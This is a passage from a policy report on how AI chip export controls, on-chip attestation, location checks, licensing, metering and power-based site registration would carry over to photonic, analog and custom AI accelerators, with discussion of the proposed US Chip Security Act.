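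The tenfold case assumes leading-edge fabs, so the EUV chokepoint would remain. HBM might no longer be a chokepoint if the new chips stored everything internally, but a training system would probably need some form of fast digital memory. If the hardware were photonic, China could also hold up production by withholding indium phosphide or packaging. The United States and its allies could still deny the chips to others, but doing so would put their own supply at risk.

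In the hundredfold case, EUV machines and TSMC's newest factories would no longer limit who could build frontier hardware. A few companies would still supply design software, general chipmaking machines and wafers, but they couldn't tell which customers were building AI chips. Lasers might be a useful control point for the first few years of a photonic industry. After that, governments would need to register the finished chips, with the cooperation of every country that made them. Low power use alone would not remove the current chokepoints, because governments could still use ASML and TSMC to control equally efficient chips made in leading-edge fabs.

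## Whether GPU and networking firms would absorb the new hardware

Governments would find it easier to register photonic or in-memory chips if Nvidia sold them than if thirty start-ups did. Nvidia has staff who handle export licenses. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia designed for China made up around 15 percent of its sales while exporting them was legal. Breaking the rules to keep its Chinese customers would put the other 85 percent at risk. A start-up with one large foreign buyer has much less reason to comply, and regulators may not know it exists.

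Established companies are also good at designing products that only just comply with a rule. After the first US chip controls, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that met the limits. The US government banned both in October 2023. Nvidia began shipping the much weaker H20 in February 2024, and the government stopped those exports in April 2025. Officials had to keep rewriting the rule, but they always knew which company was selling the chips.

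### What Nvidia and Marvell have acquired

Nvidia has already absorbed one rival design. Groq's digital inference chip, with its built-in memory, resembles some of the new hardware. On December 24, 2025, Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia and that its founder, its president and other staff would move there. Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive and keep running its cloud service. w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq’s tech for AI inference in US\$ 20 billion deal* (2026) values the deal at US\$20 billion, but Groq's statement gives no figure. By March 2026, Nvidia's range included LPUs, Groq's type of chip, as well as GPUs. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026) describes the wider range as a response to cloud companies designing their own chips.

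The license is non-exclusive, so Groq can still supply the same technology to others. Regulators know the new seller well, but they now have two companies to watch.

Nvidia's optical deals involve a different product. Coherent (2026) announced on March 2 that Nvidia was investing \$2 billion in it, had promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of its products, and would get rights to future production capacity. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest \$2 billion in Lumentum under new optics partnership* (2026) reports similar terms for Lumentum, bringing Nvidia's investment in the two companies to \$4 billion. Optics & Photonics News' *Nvidia Invests US\$4 Billion in Photonic Technology* reports that Nvidia's Spectrum-X network switches already use Lumentum's lasers and Coherent's silicon photonics.

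Marvell, which makes networking chips and helps cloud companies design accelerators, completed its purchase of Celestial AI in February 2026. Marvell calls Celestial a pioneer in optical interconnect. Fibre Systems' *Marvell breaks AI limits with Celestial AI Photonic Fabric technology deal* puts the price at about \$3.25 billion, plus up to \$2.25 billion if Celestial meets revenue targets.

The deals with Coherent, Lumentum and Celestial are all for optical links, not for photonic computing. They show that chip and networking companies will spend billions on optical parts that make their existing products work better together. A photonic processor would replace some of those products, so it's less clear that the same companies would want it.

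### Whether photonic computing would follow

Better evidence would be an established chipmaker selling a photonic processor under its own name, supporting it in its own software and ordering it in large volumes. There are reasons to expect this eventually. A large chipmaker can get the electronic parts and packaging for a photonic processor more easily than a start-up can. Lumentum has already sold its output through 2028, so a start-up might have to wait behind Nvidia for lasers. The Groq deal suggests that Nvidia will adopt another company's design if customers want cheaper inference, which the photonic industry also aims to provide. But a buyer might want a photonic company only for its optical links, which Lightmatter itself considers the more pressing need.

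Large companies already own some of the new hardware, including Microsoft's optical computer, Nokia Bell Labs' photonic training chip, IBM's NorthPole and Intel's Loihi. If one of these designs succeeded, regulators would deal with a company they know, even if no acquisition took place.

Chinese companies are the main exception. An American company that wanted to buy Lightelligence would probably need both American and Chinese approval. Local makers can also fill gaps in supply, as Huawei has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, because official Nvidia exports paused after the United States tightened controls on the H20. The effect on the world total is small so far, since Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding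 smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. A Chinese photonic industry that didn't need EUV machines could grow with fewer obstacles than Huawei has faced.

### The move from GPUs to custom digital chips

Frontier AI has already partly moved away from GPUs, so we can check what happened to the controls. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the computing capacity that five makers shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

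| Maker | Type of chip | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPU | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | Custom (TPU) | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | GPU | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | Custom (Trainium) | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | Custom (Ascend) | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Google and Amazon together supplied more than a quarter of the new capacity, but the market was still highly concentrated. The market-concentration index for these shares is about 4,800, the same as for 2.1 equal-sized firms. The table leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras, whose processors are the size of a whole silicon wafer.

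TrendForce forecasts that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026 and GPU servers 69.7 percent, according to I-Connect007's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026*. These are shares of servers shipped, not of computing capacity.

The change has been slow. Google and Broadcom have designed TPUs together since 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), so TPUs took more than a decade to reach about a fifth of the world's AI compute. Tom's Hardware reports that custom chips are expected to grow 44.6 percent in 2026 and GPUs 16.1 percent, while DIGITIMES predicts growth of 64.2 percent for custom-chip servers and 43.8 percent for GPU servers. If those rates held, custom chips would go from TrendForce's shares to matching GPUs around 2030 at the Tom's Hardware rates and around 2033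 at the DIGITIMES rates.

Most controls carried over to the custom chips without any change. TSMC manufactures for all five large American cloud and internet companies, and Broadcom and Marvell have about 95 percent of the market for helping customers design such chips. The chips also use the same high-bandwidth memory as GPUs. The US performance formula works for them too. Google's Ironwood TPU performs 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is

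$$4{,}614 \times 8 \approx 36{,}900.$$

That is well above the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review of exports to China, and Ironwood's memory bandwidth of 7,370 gigabytes per second is above the limit of 6,500. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at about 10,400, which is below the performance limit.

Sites did not get harder to find either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that a megawatt of Trainium2 supplies about 754 H100-equivalents, compared with 945 for a typical mix of Nvidia chips. A Trainium2 site therefore needs about 25 percent more power for the same computing capacity. Amazon's campus in Indiana, which runs about 700,000 of these chips for the AI developer Anthropic, had more than 600 megawatts of computing equipment in late 2025.

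The rules for counting chips needed to change. An Ironwood's peak speed at 8-bit precision is 2.3 times an H100's, and a Trainium2's is about two-thirds of an H100's, so inspectors have to convert each type to H100 equivalents before adding them up. The conversion is approximate because chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory and software.

Inspectors also need to ask about every type of accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's computing fleet at the end of 2025, with TPUs and Nvidia GPUs supplying the rest. If so, a rule that covered only GPU hours would have missed most of the fleet. Inspectors can't rely on public sources instead, since Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that Epoch AI's database gives the training hardware for only 38 percent of notable closed models. The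 mix can also change quickly. Peddie's *Anthropic is the supershopper for AI processors* reported that Anthropic was in talks to use Microsoft's Maia 200 as well.

This history is encouraging for any new chip that a large company designs and TSMC makes, but much less so for chips from older fabs, because shared manufacturing explains much of why the controls carried over.

### Chips that their designers keep

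A rule on sales to foreign customers can fail to cover chips that their designer rents out instead of selling. Until 2026, Google was the only direct customer for TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Other companies rented time on them. When Google installs a TPU in an American data center and rents it out, no foreign customer receives a chip, so the ordinary export license does not apply. The new US rule on remote access, which sets a limit equal to about 325 Ironwood chips, addresses part of this problem for chips abroad.

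In-house chips still leave a record of transactions between companies. Google designs the overall architecture, but Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, and Google then buys them from Broadcom. A government that required reports from Broadcom or TSMC could count every TPU without waiting for Google to sell one. These records would disappear only if a cloud company made chips in its own factory. Production would be harder to track if the company used several small factories that also made other products.

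Regulators could also focus on the companies that own the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If these companies designed their own photonic or in-memory chips, regulators would have more designs to track but not necessarily more owners.

### How optical links could spread out a site

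Optical links could make data centers harder to find even if all the computing stayed on GPUs. How far apart the chips can be depends on how often they have to exchange data.

Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, and each processes half of every batch of 10 million tokens. If they have 100,000 H100s between them, running at 40 percent of peak speed, the arithmetic for one batch takes about 1.5 seconds. The sites then have to combine their gradients. At 16 bits per parameter, each site sends 16 terabits, which takes 16 seconds over a connection of 1 terabit per second but only 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits per second. With the faster connection, the two sites could train almost as quickly as a single site with all the chips, provided some of the exchange happened during the arithmetic. Broadcom already sells a networking chip for this, the Jericho 4, which handles 51.2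 terabits per second and is designed to connect more than a million accelerators across data centers.

Distance itself adds little delay to that exchange, since light takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometers through fiber. But chips that share the work of a single layer have to stay close together, because they exchange results many times for each batch of data. With 400 exchanges in sequence, the light's travel time adds 0.2 seconds at 100 kilometers and only 20 microseconds at 10 meters.

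Celestial's technology is for these short distances. Marvell's *Photonic Fabric™ Technology* claims that the technology can extend a tightly connected group of chips from one rack to several racks many meters apart. Operators could then put fewer chips in each rack, and the building might look more like an ordinary data center.

Spreading a site over several locations matters most when the hardware is also efficient. Ten sites that share a 950-megawatt training run would each draw 95 megawatts, which is still hard to hide. With hardware ten times as efficient, each would draw 9.5 megawatts, about the same as a single site in the hundredfold case and just below the 10 megawatts at which satellite images seem to work reliably. The developer would need ten buildings, more staff and a lot of fiber between the sites. An inspector who found one site could follow its network connections to the others.

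### Ownership in the three cases

Established companies seem most likely to absorb new hardware if it is used only for inference, because the Groq deal followed that pattern. Nvidia could sell photonic or in-memory chips alongside the GPUs used for training, and regulators could add the new chips to existing licenses and reports. But independent makers and Chinese companies could sell inference chips too, and cloud companies could keep their own designs in-house.

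In the tenfold case, governments could cope with many sellers because the chips would still come from leading-edge fabs. The TPU is a good precedent, since regulators can count chips at the manufacturer even when a cloud company designs them for itself. Optical links would be a bigger worry, because they could let developers split an already smaller training site into pieces that satellites might miss.

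The hundredfold case assumes that new firms make the hardware, and acquiring them would only partly help regulators. If Nvidia or Microsoft bought the leading start-up, a regulator could control its future sales through a company it already knows. But the older fabs could still make similar chips for someone else, former employees could start competitors, and American firms probably couldn't buy Chinese makers.

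## Carrying attestation, licensing and location checks over to other chips

A register of AI chip sales can go out of date because owners can resell the chips or move them abroad. Inspectors can visit to check, and hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or attached to a chip that report or limit its use, could do part of that work remotely. Some of these mechanisms need only a small digital controller with a secret key, so they would work about as well on a photonic or analog accelerator as on a GPU. Others depend on how the chip does arithmetic and would need a new design.

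### Attestation

In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity and its software. During manufacturing, the maker gives each chip a private key that nobody can read from outside and certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts, a short program that nobody can change computes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and the chip folds each hash into a running measurement:

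$$m_{k+1} = H\big(m_k \,\|\, H(\text{program}_{k+1})\big),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings of bits. Changing any of the programs changes the final value. An inspector's computer then sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the measurement. The inspector checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value for approved firmware. The random number shows that the report is new and not a recording.

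The chip needs a protected key, fixed start-up code, and circuits for hashing and signing, none of which involves multiplying matrices. A photonic or analog accelerator already has a digital controller to load its weights and run its converters, and designers can put the security functions there.

AI chips often have such functions already, because the functions also protect customers from hackers. Baker and colleagues describe some versions as commonplace. An H100 can produce signed reports as part of a feature that hides a customer's data from the data center's operator. Google puts its Titan security chip in its servers, and Amazon's Trainium servers run on its Nitro system, which checks the server's firmware. But evidence about a server is weaker than evidence about each accelerator inside it, since someone could swap the accelerators.

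A start-up could also use an open design. OpenTitan, which Google and the nonprofit lowRISC started, is a complete security chip, while Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block that designers can build into a larger chip. Engineers from rival governments can read either design and look for flaws. But they would also need to know that the factory made the chip as designed. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an open research problem. This may be easier for chips from older fabs, because their features are larger.

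A photonic accelerator may have its optical core and its controller on separate pieces of silicon, which complicates attestation because a valid report from the controller does not prove that the declared core is attached to it. Small differences between optical devices might help, because the controller could measure them and use them as a fingerprint of the core.

Analog chips also complicate reports on which model a chip is running. A digital chip can hash the weights in its memory. An analog chip can't do this reliably, because its weights drift and it can read them only approximately, and a one-bit difference produces a completely different hash. The controller would instead have to hash the digital weights before writing them to the analog cells. Its report would then show which model it had loaded, but not the exact weights the cells held later.

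### Location checks

A location check uses the same key and a clock. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply takes $t$ milliseconds, the distance to the chip is at most

$$d = \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t \text{ kilometers}.$$

A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometers of the landmark. A more cautious limit is 750 kilometers, because radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, so a 5-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore would rule out China by a wide margin.

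Slow networks and detours can only make a chip seem farther away, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near, as long as its key has never left it. A late reply could come from anywhere. A missing reply might mean that someone smuggled the chip, that it broke, or that its owner switched it off, and an inspector would have to find out which.

None of this depends on the type of arithmetic a chip uses, but the controller's speed matters. If the controller takes 10 milliseconds to sign and the signal travels for 5 milliseconds, the reply arrives after 15 milliseconds, and the inspector can only place the chip within 1,500 kilometers. Designers can avoid this delay by having the chip return a short answer at once and sign it afterward. The check also locates only the part that holds the key. If one controller runs many optical cores, each core needs to be tied to it in some way,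 or an owner could move the cores and leave the controller behind.

There is reasonable evidence that location checks work on today's chips. Reuters reported in 2025 that independent experts agreed with Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location-check rules, points to working prototypes on H100s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its TPUs across its data centers. If so, the method has already carried over to one kind of chip that isn't a GPU. However, TPUs are digital, like GPUs, and Alphabet has no reason to fool its own system.

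### Offline licensing

A licensing mechanism goes further than a report, because the chip needs permission to keep working. Offline licensing doesn't require a constant connection. The chip generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a license file containing this number, the chip's identity and a limit on use. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key, which the manufacturer permanently stored in the chip. A counter then runs down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, a gate stops the chip from working until the owner loads a new license.

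A license for $10^{21}$ operations would last about a month on an H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed. A training run at the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations would use up 10,000 of these licenses, so a developer could not reach the threshold without the authority noticing.

The identity check and the signature carry over to other chips. The gate has to be part of something the chip cannot work without. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie to scatter small security blocks across a chip, each of which checks the license and can switch off essential logic nearby. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. With so many blocks, a fault in one matters little, but the blocks are exposed because no single protected boundary surrounds them.

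This would be harder to build into small or optical chips. An analog chip with a billion transistors could fit only 250 blocks if they were limited to 1 percent of the chip. An optical core contains few transistors or none, so the gate would have to control the converters, the lasers or the loading of weights. The converters look like the best choice, since the core is useless without them and they are usually custom parts, while a laser is a standard product that an owner can replace.

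Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans a bill for 2027 requiring every advanced processor to verify its license before it can connect.

### Counting operations

A meter records how much work a chip has done. H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. Ansari says regulators could adapt these at low cost but considers them the weakest option against a determined owner, because they are debugging tools that anyone who controls the firmware can access. He rates secure on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

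Digital in-memory chips could have similar counters, since they still carry out separate multiplications and additions. In an analog array, no circuit performs an individual multiplication that a counter could record. The controller could instead count how often it sends a list of inputs, or vector, to the array. If the array has $m$ rows and $n$ columns and receives $K$ vectors, the number of operations is

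$$C = 2mnK,$$

with one multiplication and one addition for each cell. Lightmatter's photonic processor shows that this can work. A vector takes 32,768 operations in one of its four 128-by-128 cores, so its rated speed of 65.5 trillion operations per second corresponds to about 500 million vectors per second in each core. The digital side of the processor handles every one of them.

The result still means something different from a count on a GPU. Analog training may need more operations to produce an equally good model, about 1.8 times as many in simulations by Wu and colleagues. It is also unclear which bit length to use in the US performance formula. Those simulations used 16-bit input converters and 9-bit output converters. Using 16 bits gives a rating 78 percent higher than using 9, and neither figure describes the array's real precision.

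Other designs would need other units.

| Hardware | What a controller could count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPU or custom digital chip | Operations in each number format | Making the counter secure |
| Digital in-memory chip | Operations | Making the counter secure |
| Analog or photonic array | Vectors sent, times the size of the array | Precision has no fixed number of bits |
| Optical computer whose signal loops until it settles | Running time | One result may take many multiplications |
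| Spiking chip | Pulses that reach a connection | The same task takes more or less work depending on the input |

The simplest substitute is to measure operating time. If a laboratory has measured a chip's peak speed $R$, the chip cannot perform more than $Rt$ operations in $t$ seconds. Any controller can count seconds of operation, so this limit works for every row except perhaps the last, where the laboratory would first have to define an operation. But the limit overstates the work of a chip that runs below its peak. If a chip averages 40 percent of its peak, the limit is 2.5 times the actual total, and a run of $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations would look as if it had reached $10^{25}$. A regulator could use the limit to decide which runs to examine and then ask for better records.

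### Rerunning a workload to check it

A meter shows how much work a chip did, but not whether the developer described that work truthfully. To check the description, an inspector can take a model's saved weights from one point in training, repeat the next few steps on the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved weights.

GPUs do not always give identical results either, because rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Developers can fix that order, though this usually slows the computation. If a developer has declared its training run accurately, rerunning it on the same kind of chip then reproduces the result to the last bit. Even one undeclared training example would almost certainly change the result.

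No software setting removes the noise from an analog chip. The inspector has to accept small differences, and anything the developer did that causes only a small difference will pass too. Suppose the noise in each run has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Two honest runs then differ with a standard deviation of

$$s = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2} \approx 1.41\,\sigma.$$

If the inspector accepts differences of up to $3s$, only about one honest result in 370 fails. The inspector catches 98 percent of undeclared changes that shift the result by $5s$. If the hardware were ten times as noisy, $s$ would be ten times as large, so the same change would shift the result by only $0.5s$, and the inspector would catch it 0.6 percent of the time.

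Repeating the rerun doesn't help much. Averaging $n$ reruns reduces the noise in the reruns but not in the developer's original run, so the standard deviation of the difference only falls from $1.41\sigma$ toward $\sigma$. Checking many different steps works better. If a violation shifted 100 results by $0.5s$ in the same direction, their average would reveal it about as reliably as the single large shift. This assumes that errors cancel out when there is no violation. They may not, because two analog chips can differ in consistent ways, as the Nokia Bell Labs team found when it loaded the same weights onto imperfect photonic devices.

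The outputs of a finished model have the same problem. If an analog language model agreed with a digital copy on 99.8 percent of tokens, the rate at which Microsoft's optical computer matched its simulation on images, only 13.5 percent of 1,000-token answers would match in full. An inspector would have to compare one token at a time, giving both versions the same preceding text, and accept a few mismatches. To do that, the inspector would need to know how many mismatches to expect from an honest operator's hardware.

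Some designs would still allow an exact check of part of the work. If the gradient is calculated digitally, as in Wu and colleagues' design, a developer could record the inputs and errors from the analog arrays, and an inspector could repeat the gradient calculation exactly. The inputs alone can take up terabytes per step, so the developer could save only a sample of steps, and the inspector would have to choose which ones.

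### Devices outside the chip

Inspectors could get around some of these problems by putting their own equipment next to an accelerator instead of relying on functions inside it. The best-known design is FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee. In the version Ansari describes, a separate "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all instructions and data going in and out. It can count operations without double-counting and check that the chip follows agreed rules. Its designers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for the security functions.

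A guarantee processor can monitor the data entering and leaving a photonic core regardless of how the core works. How much that data reveals depends on where the weights are stored. Lightmatter's processor repeatedly loads its weights from electronic memory, so a device on that connection could identify the model. An in-memory chip loads its weights once and afterward exchanges only the results of each layer. Those results reveal less, but they are easier to inspect because there is less data.

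Baker and colleagues discuss two kinds of external device. Network taps copy the data chips send each other, and the inspector's computers check whether the traffic fits the declared work. Analog sensors measure quantities such as power use, so inspectors can check whether the declared workloads account for all of the site's activity. Owners could fit some versions of both to existing chips. The strongest taps would need new hardware around the chip, and both sides would have to examine every device for hidden functions. Baker and colleagues write that people will probably be able to get around the on-chip and external methods until researchers make substantial progress.

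Optical links between chips should not stop a tap from working, since engineers already split light signals for monitoring. Power sensors would have more trouble with photonic processors. In the H100 test described earlier, background power was 125 watts, and the chip can draw 700. A meter with an error of 5 percent at full power is off by 35 watts, which is 6 percent of the 575-watt range between them. Suppose that a photonic processor draws 78 watts when busy and 70 when idle, because its lasers and converters stay on. The same percentage error would be about 4 watts, or half the range, and the inspector could barely tell whether the chip had done any work. Power sensors would work better on a spiking chip, because its power use closely follows its activity.

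Nobody seems to have established how much overhead these systems would add at full scale. Ansari says it is an open question how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic went through a guarantee processor. Inspectors would also need sensors, sealed enclosures and trusted clusters for rerunning work, though Baker and colleagues expect the clusters to be small. Rerunning 1 percent of the work of 100,000 H100s takes 1,000 H100s, which use about 1.3 megawatts, compared with 130 megawatts for the whole site. If photonic hardware did the same work on 13 megawatts and the inspectors still used GPUs, their cluster would need a tenth as much power as the site. If the photonic hardware were 100 times as energy-efficient as GPUs, the cluster would need as much power as the site.

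Ansari has also rated other ways to monitor computing on a four-level scale: "currently deployable" (working systems or prototypes exist), "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative".

| What the monitoring uses | Ansari's rating | What new hardware would change |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' metadata and billing records | Currently deployable | Little, once providers list the new chips |
| Software that recognizes AI training | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term against evasion | It would need examples from the new chips |
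| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Nothing |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for large loads; near-term for identifying AI | A new conversion from power to computing |
| Meters on the chip | Requires R&D | A new unit for some chips |

The software in the second row has recognized training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. It uses signals such as power, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the processor's cores are. In-memory chips would produce much less memory traffic, so software trained on GPU data might misclassify their workloads. Another proposed signal, the share of a chip's instructions that multiply and add, would be of little use on an analog array.

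Ansari argues that external devices should make tampering evident, much as nuclear inspectors' seals show whether someone has opened a container. The devices don't have to be impossible to defeat. This standard suits new hardware because an inspector can examine a seal or an enclosure without understanding the chip inside.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring a modest version of these checks. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required location verification for exported AI chips within 180 days. Later drafts allow other methods. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga submitted in June 2026, would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that go to or move within foreign countries.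 The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a product to a country of concern, such as one under a US arms embargo.

Exporters could meet the requirement through regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site, location checks using a landmark server, or regular statements by a trusted company that it still has all its chips. The Act calls these statements attestations, but they are promises by a company, not signatures produced by a chip. The Commerce Department could also keep a record of every covered product abroad, with its location and current user.

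The same text limits what the department can demand. It would not direct the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to a chip, and it would not apply to chips in the United States. The Act would therefore help officials find smuggled chips but would not let them turn the chips off or measure training.

The direct cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of \$12 million through 2031. The estimate is for the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

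Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its later conduct supports it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia will require foreign customers that specialize in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

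In early December 2026, the Act was not yet law. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill, and according to Eastland's unnamed sources, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to keep it in the final package, which Congress still had to release and pass. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law with few changes. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed the Act as of November.

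### Whether the Act would cover a photonic or analog chip

The June text doesn't limit the Act to GPUs. It covers products in several US export-control categories, chiefly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It also covers related categories ending in ".z". The Commerce Department created these by rule (Federal Register, 2023) for products that belong in other categories, such as encryption equipment, but also meet the thresholds for advanced chips.

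Category 3A090 depends on performance. Its notes list in-memory processors among the chips it can include, so an unusual design is no exemption. The 2023 rule set the main threshold at a total processing performance of 4,800. For Lightmatter's photonic processor, the rating is only

$$65.5 \times 16 \approx 1{,}050,$$

far below the threshold. A developer could build a powerful cluster from many such processors without buying a single one that the category covers. If the maker put five of them in one package, their combined rating would pass 4,800.

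The Act also covers "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". This is broader than the Senate's original wording, which extended only to export categories similar to the listed ones. The June text doesn't define "functionally equivalent". The Commerce Department could argue that a photonic accelerator is functionally equivalent to a covered GPU even if nobody can agree on its rating, and a manufacturer could argue that a chip with a fifteenth of an H100's speed isn't equivalent to anything on the list.

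Several exclusions could also apply. The Act leaves out central processors that are not "graphics processing units or similar products", as well as network chips that mainly route traffic. An optical chip that both connected processors and did some arithmetic might or might not qualify for the network-chip exclusion. The Act also exempts products that are not "designed or marketed" for data centers, and it directs the Commerce Department to keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-center products. Analog chips that a start-up sold for factories or vehicles could therefore be exempt, even if someone later put thousands of them in one building.

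Even when a chip belongs in the category, officials may have trouble proving it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledges that factories often can't verify a customer's performance claims. The bureau had told factories to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. After finding that smaller chips could also exceed the performance limit, it now relies more on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which factories can check. Neither criterion would flag an optical core from an older fab. The November 2026 rule on remote access uses the same categories, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so it has the same difficulty.

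If the Act did cover a new chip, compliance would be fairly easy. A controller with a key could answer location checks. If the chip's maker had left out the key, the Commerce Department would have to accept inventories and inspections instead, because it could not demand physical changes for a location check.

### On-chip checks in the three cases

In the inference-only case, GPU-like chips would still compute the weight updates, so inspectors could use the same attestation, meters and reruns for that part of training. The new chips could report their location and firmware. If the new chips were analog, inspectors could no longer exactly repeat the attempts that a model generated for reinforcement learning. Inspectors could still rerun the updates on the recorded attempts, but they could not be certain that the declared model had generated those attempts.

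The tenfold case offers the best chance to improve on today's controls. The chips would pass through a few leading-edge fabs, and governments could ask designers to include keys, secure start-up and a license gate before the first large shipments, which is no longer possible with GPUs. If the chips were analog, meters would need a new unit, and regulators could use running time until engineers agreed on one. The Act would probably cover any single chip powerful enough to replace a GPU, but perhaps not many weaker chips used together.

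In the hundredfold case, the technology would still work, because an older fab can make a good security controller, but it would be hard to get every manufacturer to include one. US law could cover chips exported from the United States and some foreign chips made with American technology, but a new company elsewhere might leave out the controller or keep a copy of its keys. The June text also lets the Commerce Department waive the Act's requirements if they burden American companies too much and export controls have failed to deal with large numbers of foreign chips that the Act doesn't cover. Strong foreign competition in photonic chips could therefore lead the department to drop the checks on American chips as well.

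## Rules for sites, cloud services and models that do not name a chip type

A chipmaker can leave the security controller out of a chip, but the chip still has to sit in a building that uses electricity, and someone still has to train a model on it. Governments can write rules for the building, for the customers who rent computing time there, or for the finished model, without naming a type of chip. Most of these rules still rely on assumptions about hardware, often in the unit used to set the threshold.

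### Registering sites by their power

A site-level rule could require the owner of any data center that draws more than a certain amount of power to register it, report its electricity use and let inspectors in. Inspectors would then have to search only for owners who failed to register.

US export guidance already uses a power threshold. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), chip sellers should check whether a customer's data center can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. Sites that large "merit additional scrutiny" because they could be used to train models for companies in countries of concern. The guidance also warns sellers about data centers that cannot confirm they have enough power, cooling and space for the chips they have ordered, because those chips may be going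 somewhere else.

An order for more chips than a site can power is a useful warning sign because GPUs use so much power. A warehouse with a 1-megawatt connection cannot run 10,000 H100s, so an order that large would look suspicious. If new chips provided the same computing capacity with a tenth of the power, the warehouse could run them and the order would look normal.

A fixed power threshold becomes less effective as hardware improves, because a site just below it can hold more computing capacity. If hardware becomes $g$ times as energy-efficient, a regulator has to lower the threshold from 10 megawatts to $10/g$ megawatts to keep covering every site with 10,000 H100-equivalents.

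| Efficiency of the hardware | Largest site below 10 MW | Threshold that catches 10,000 H100-equivalents | What else uses that much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Other data centers, cryptocurrency mines |
| 10 times the H100 | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 times the H100 | 1,000,000 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Mid-sized businesses of all kinds |

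Legislators could exempt hospitals and warehouses by applying the rule only to data centers. If one team of inspectors can visit 200 sites a year, then on the estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world's data centers above 10 megawatts would take 2 to 7 teams, and those above 100 kilowatts would take 50 to 150. That is expensive but possible. However, someone could hide a data center by calling it a warehouse. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover warehouses too, and inspectors would spend most of their time visiting real cold-storage warehouses.

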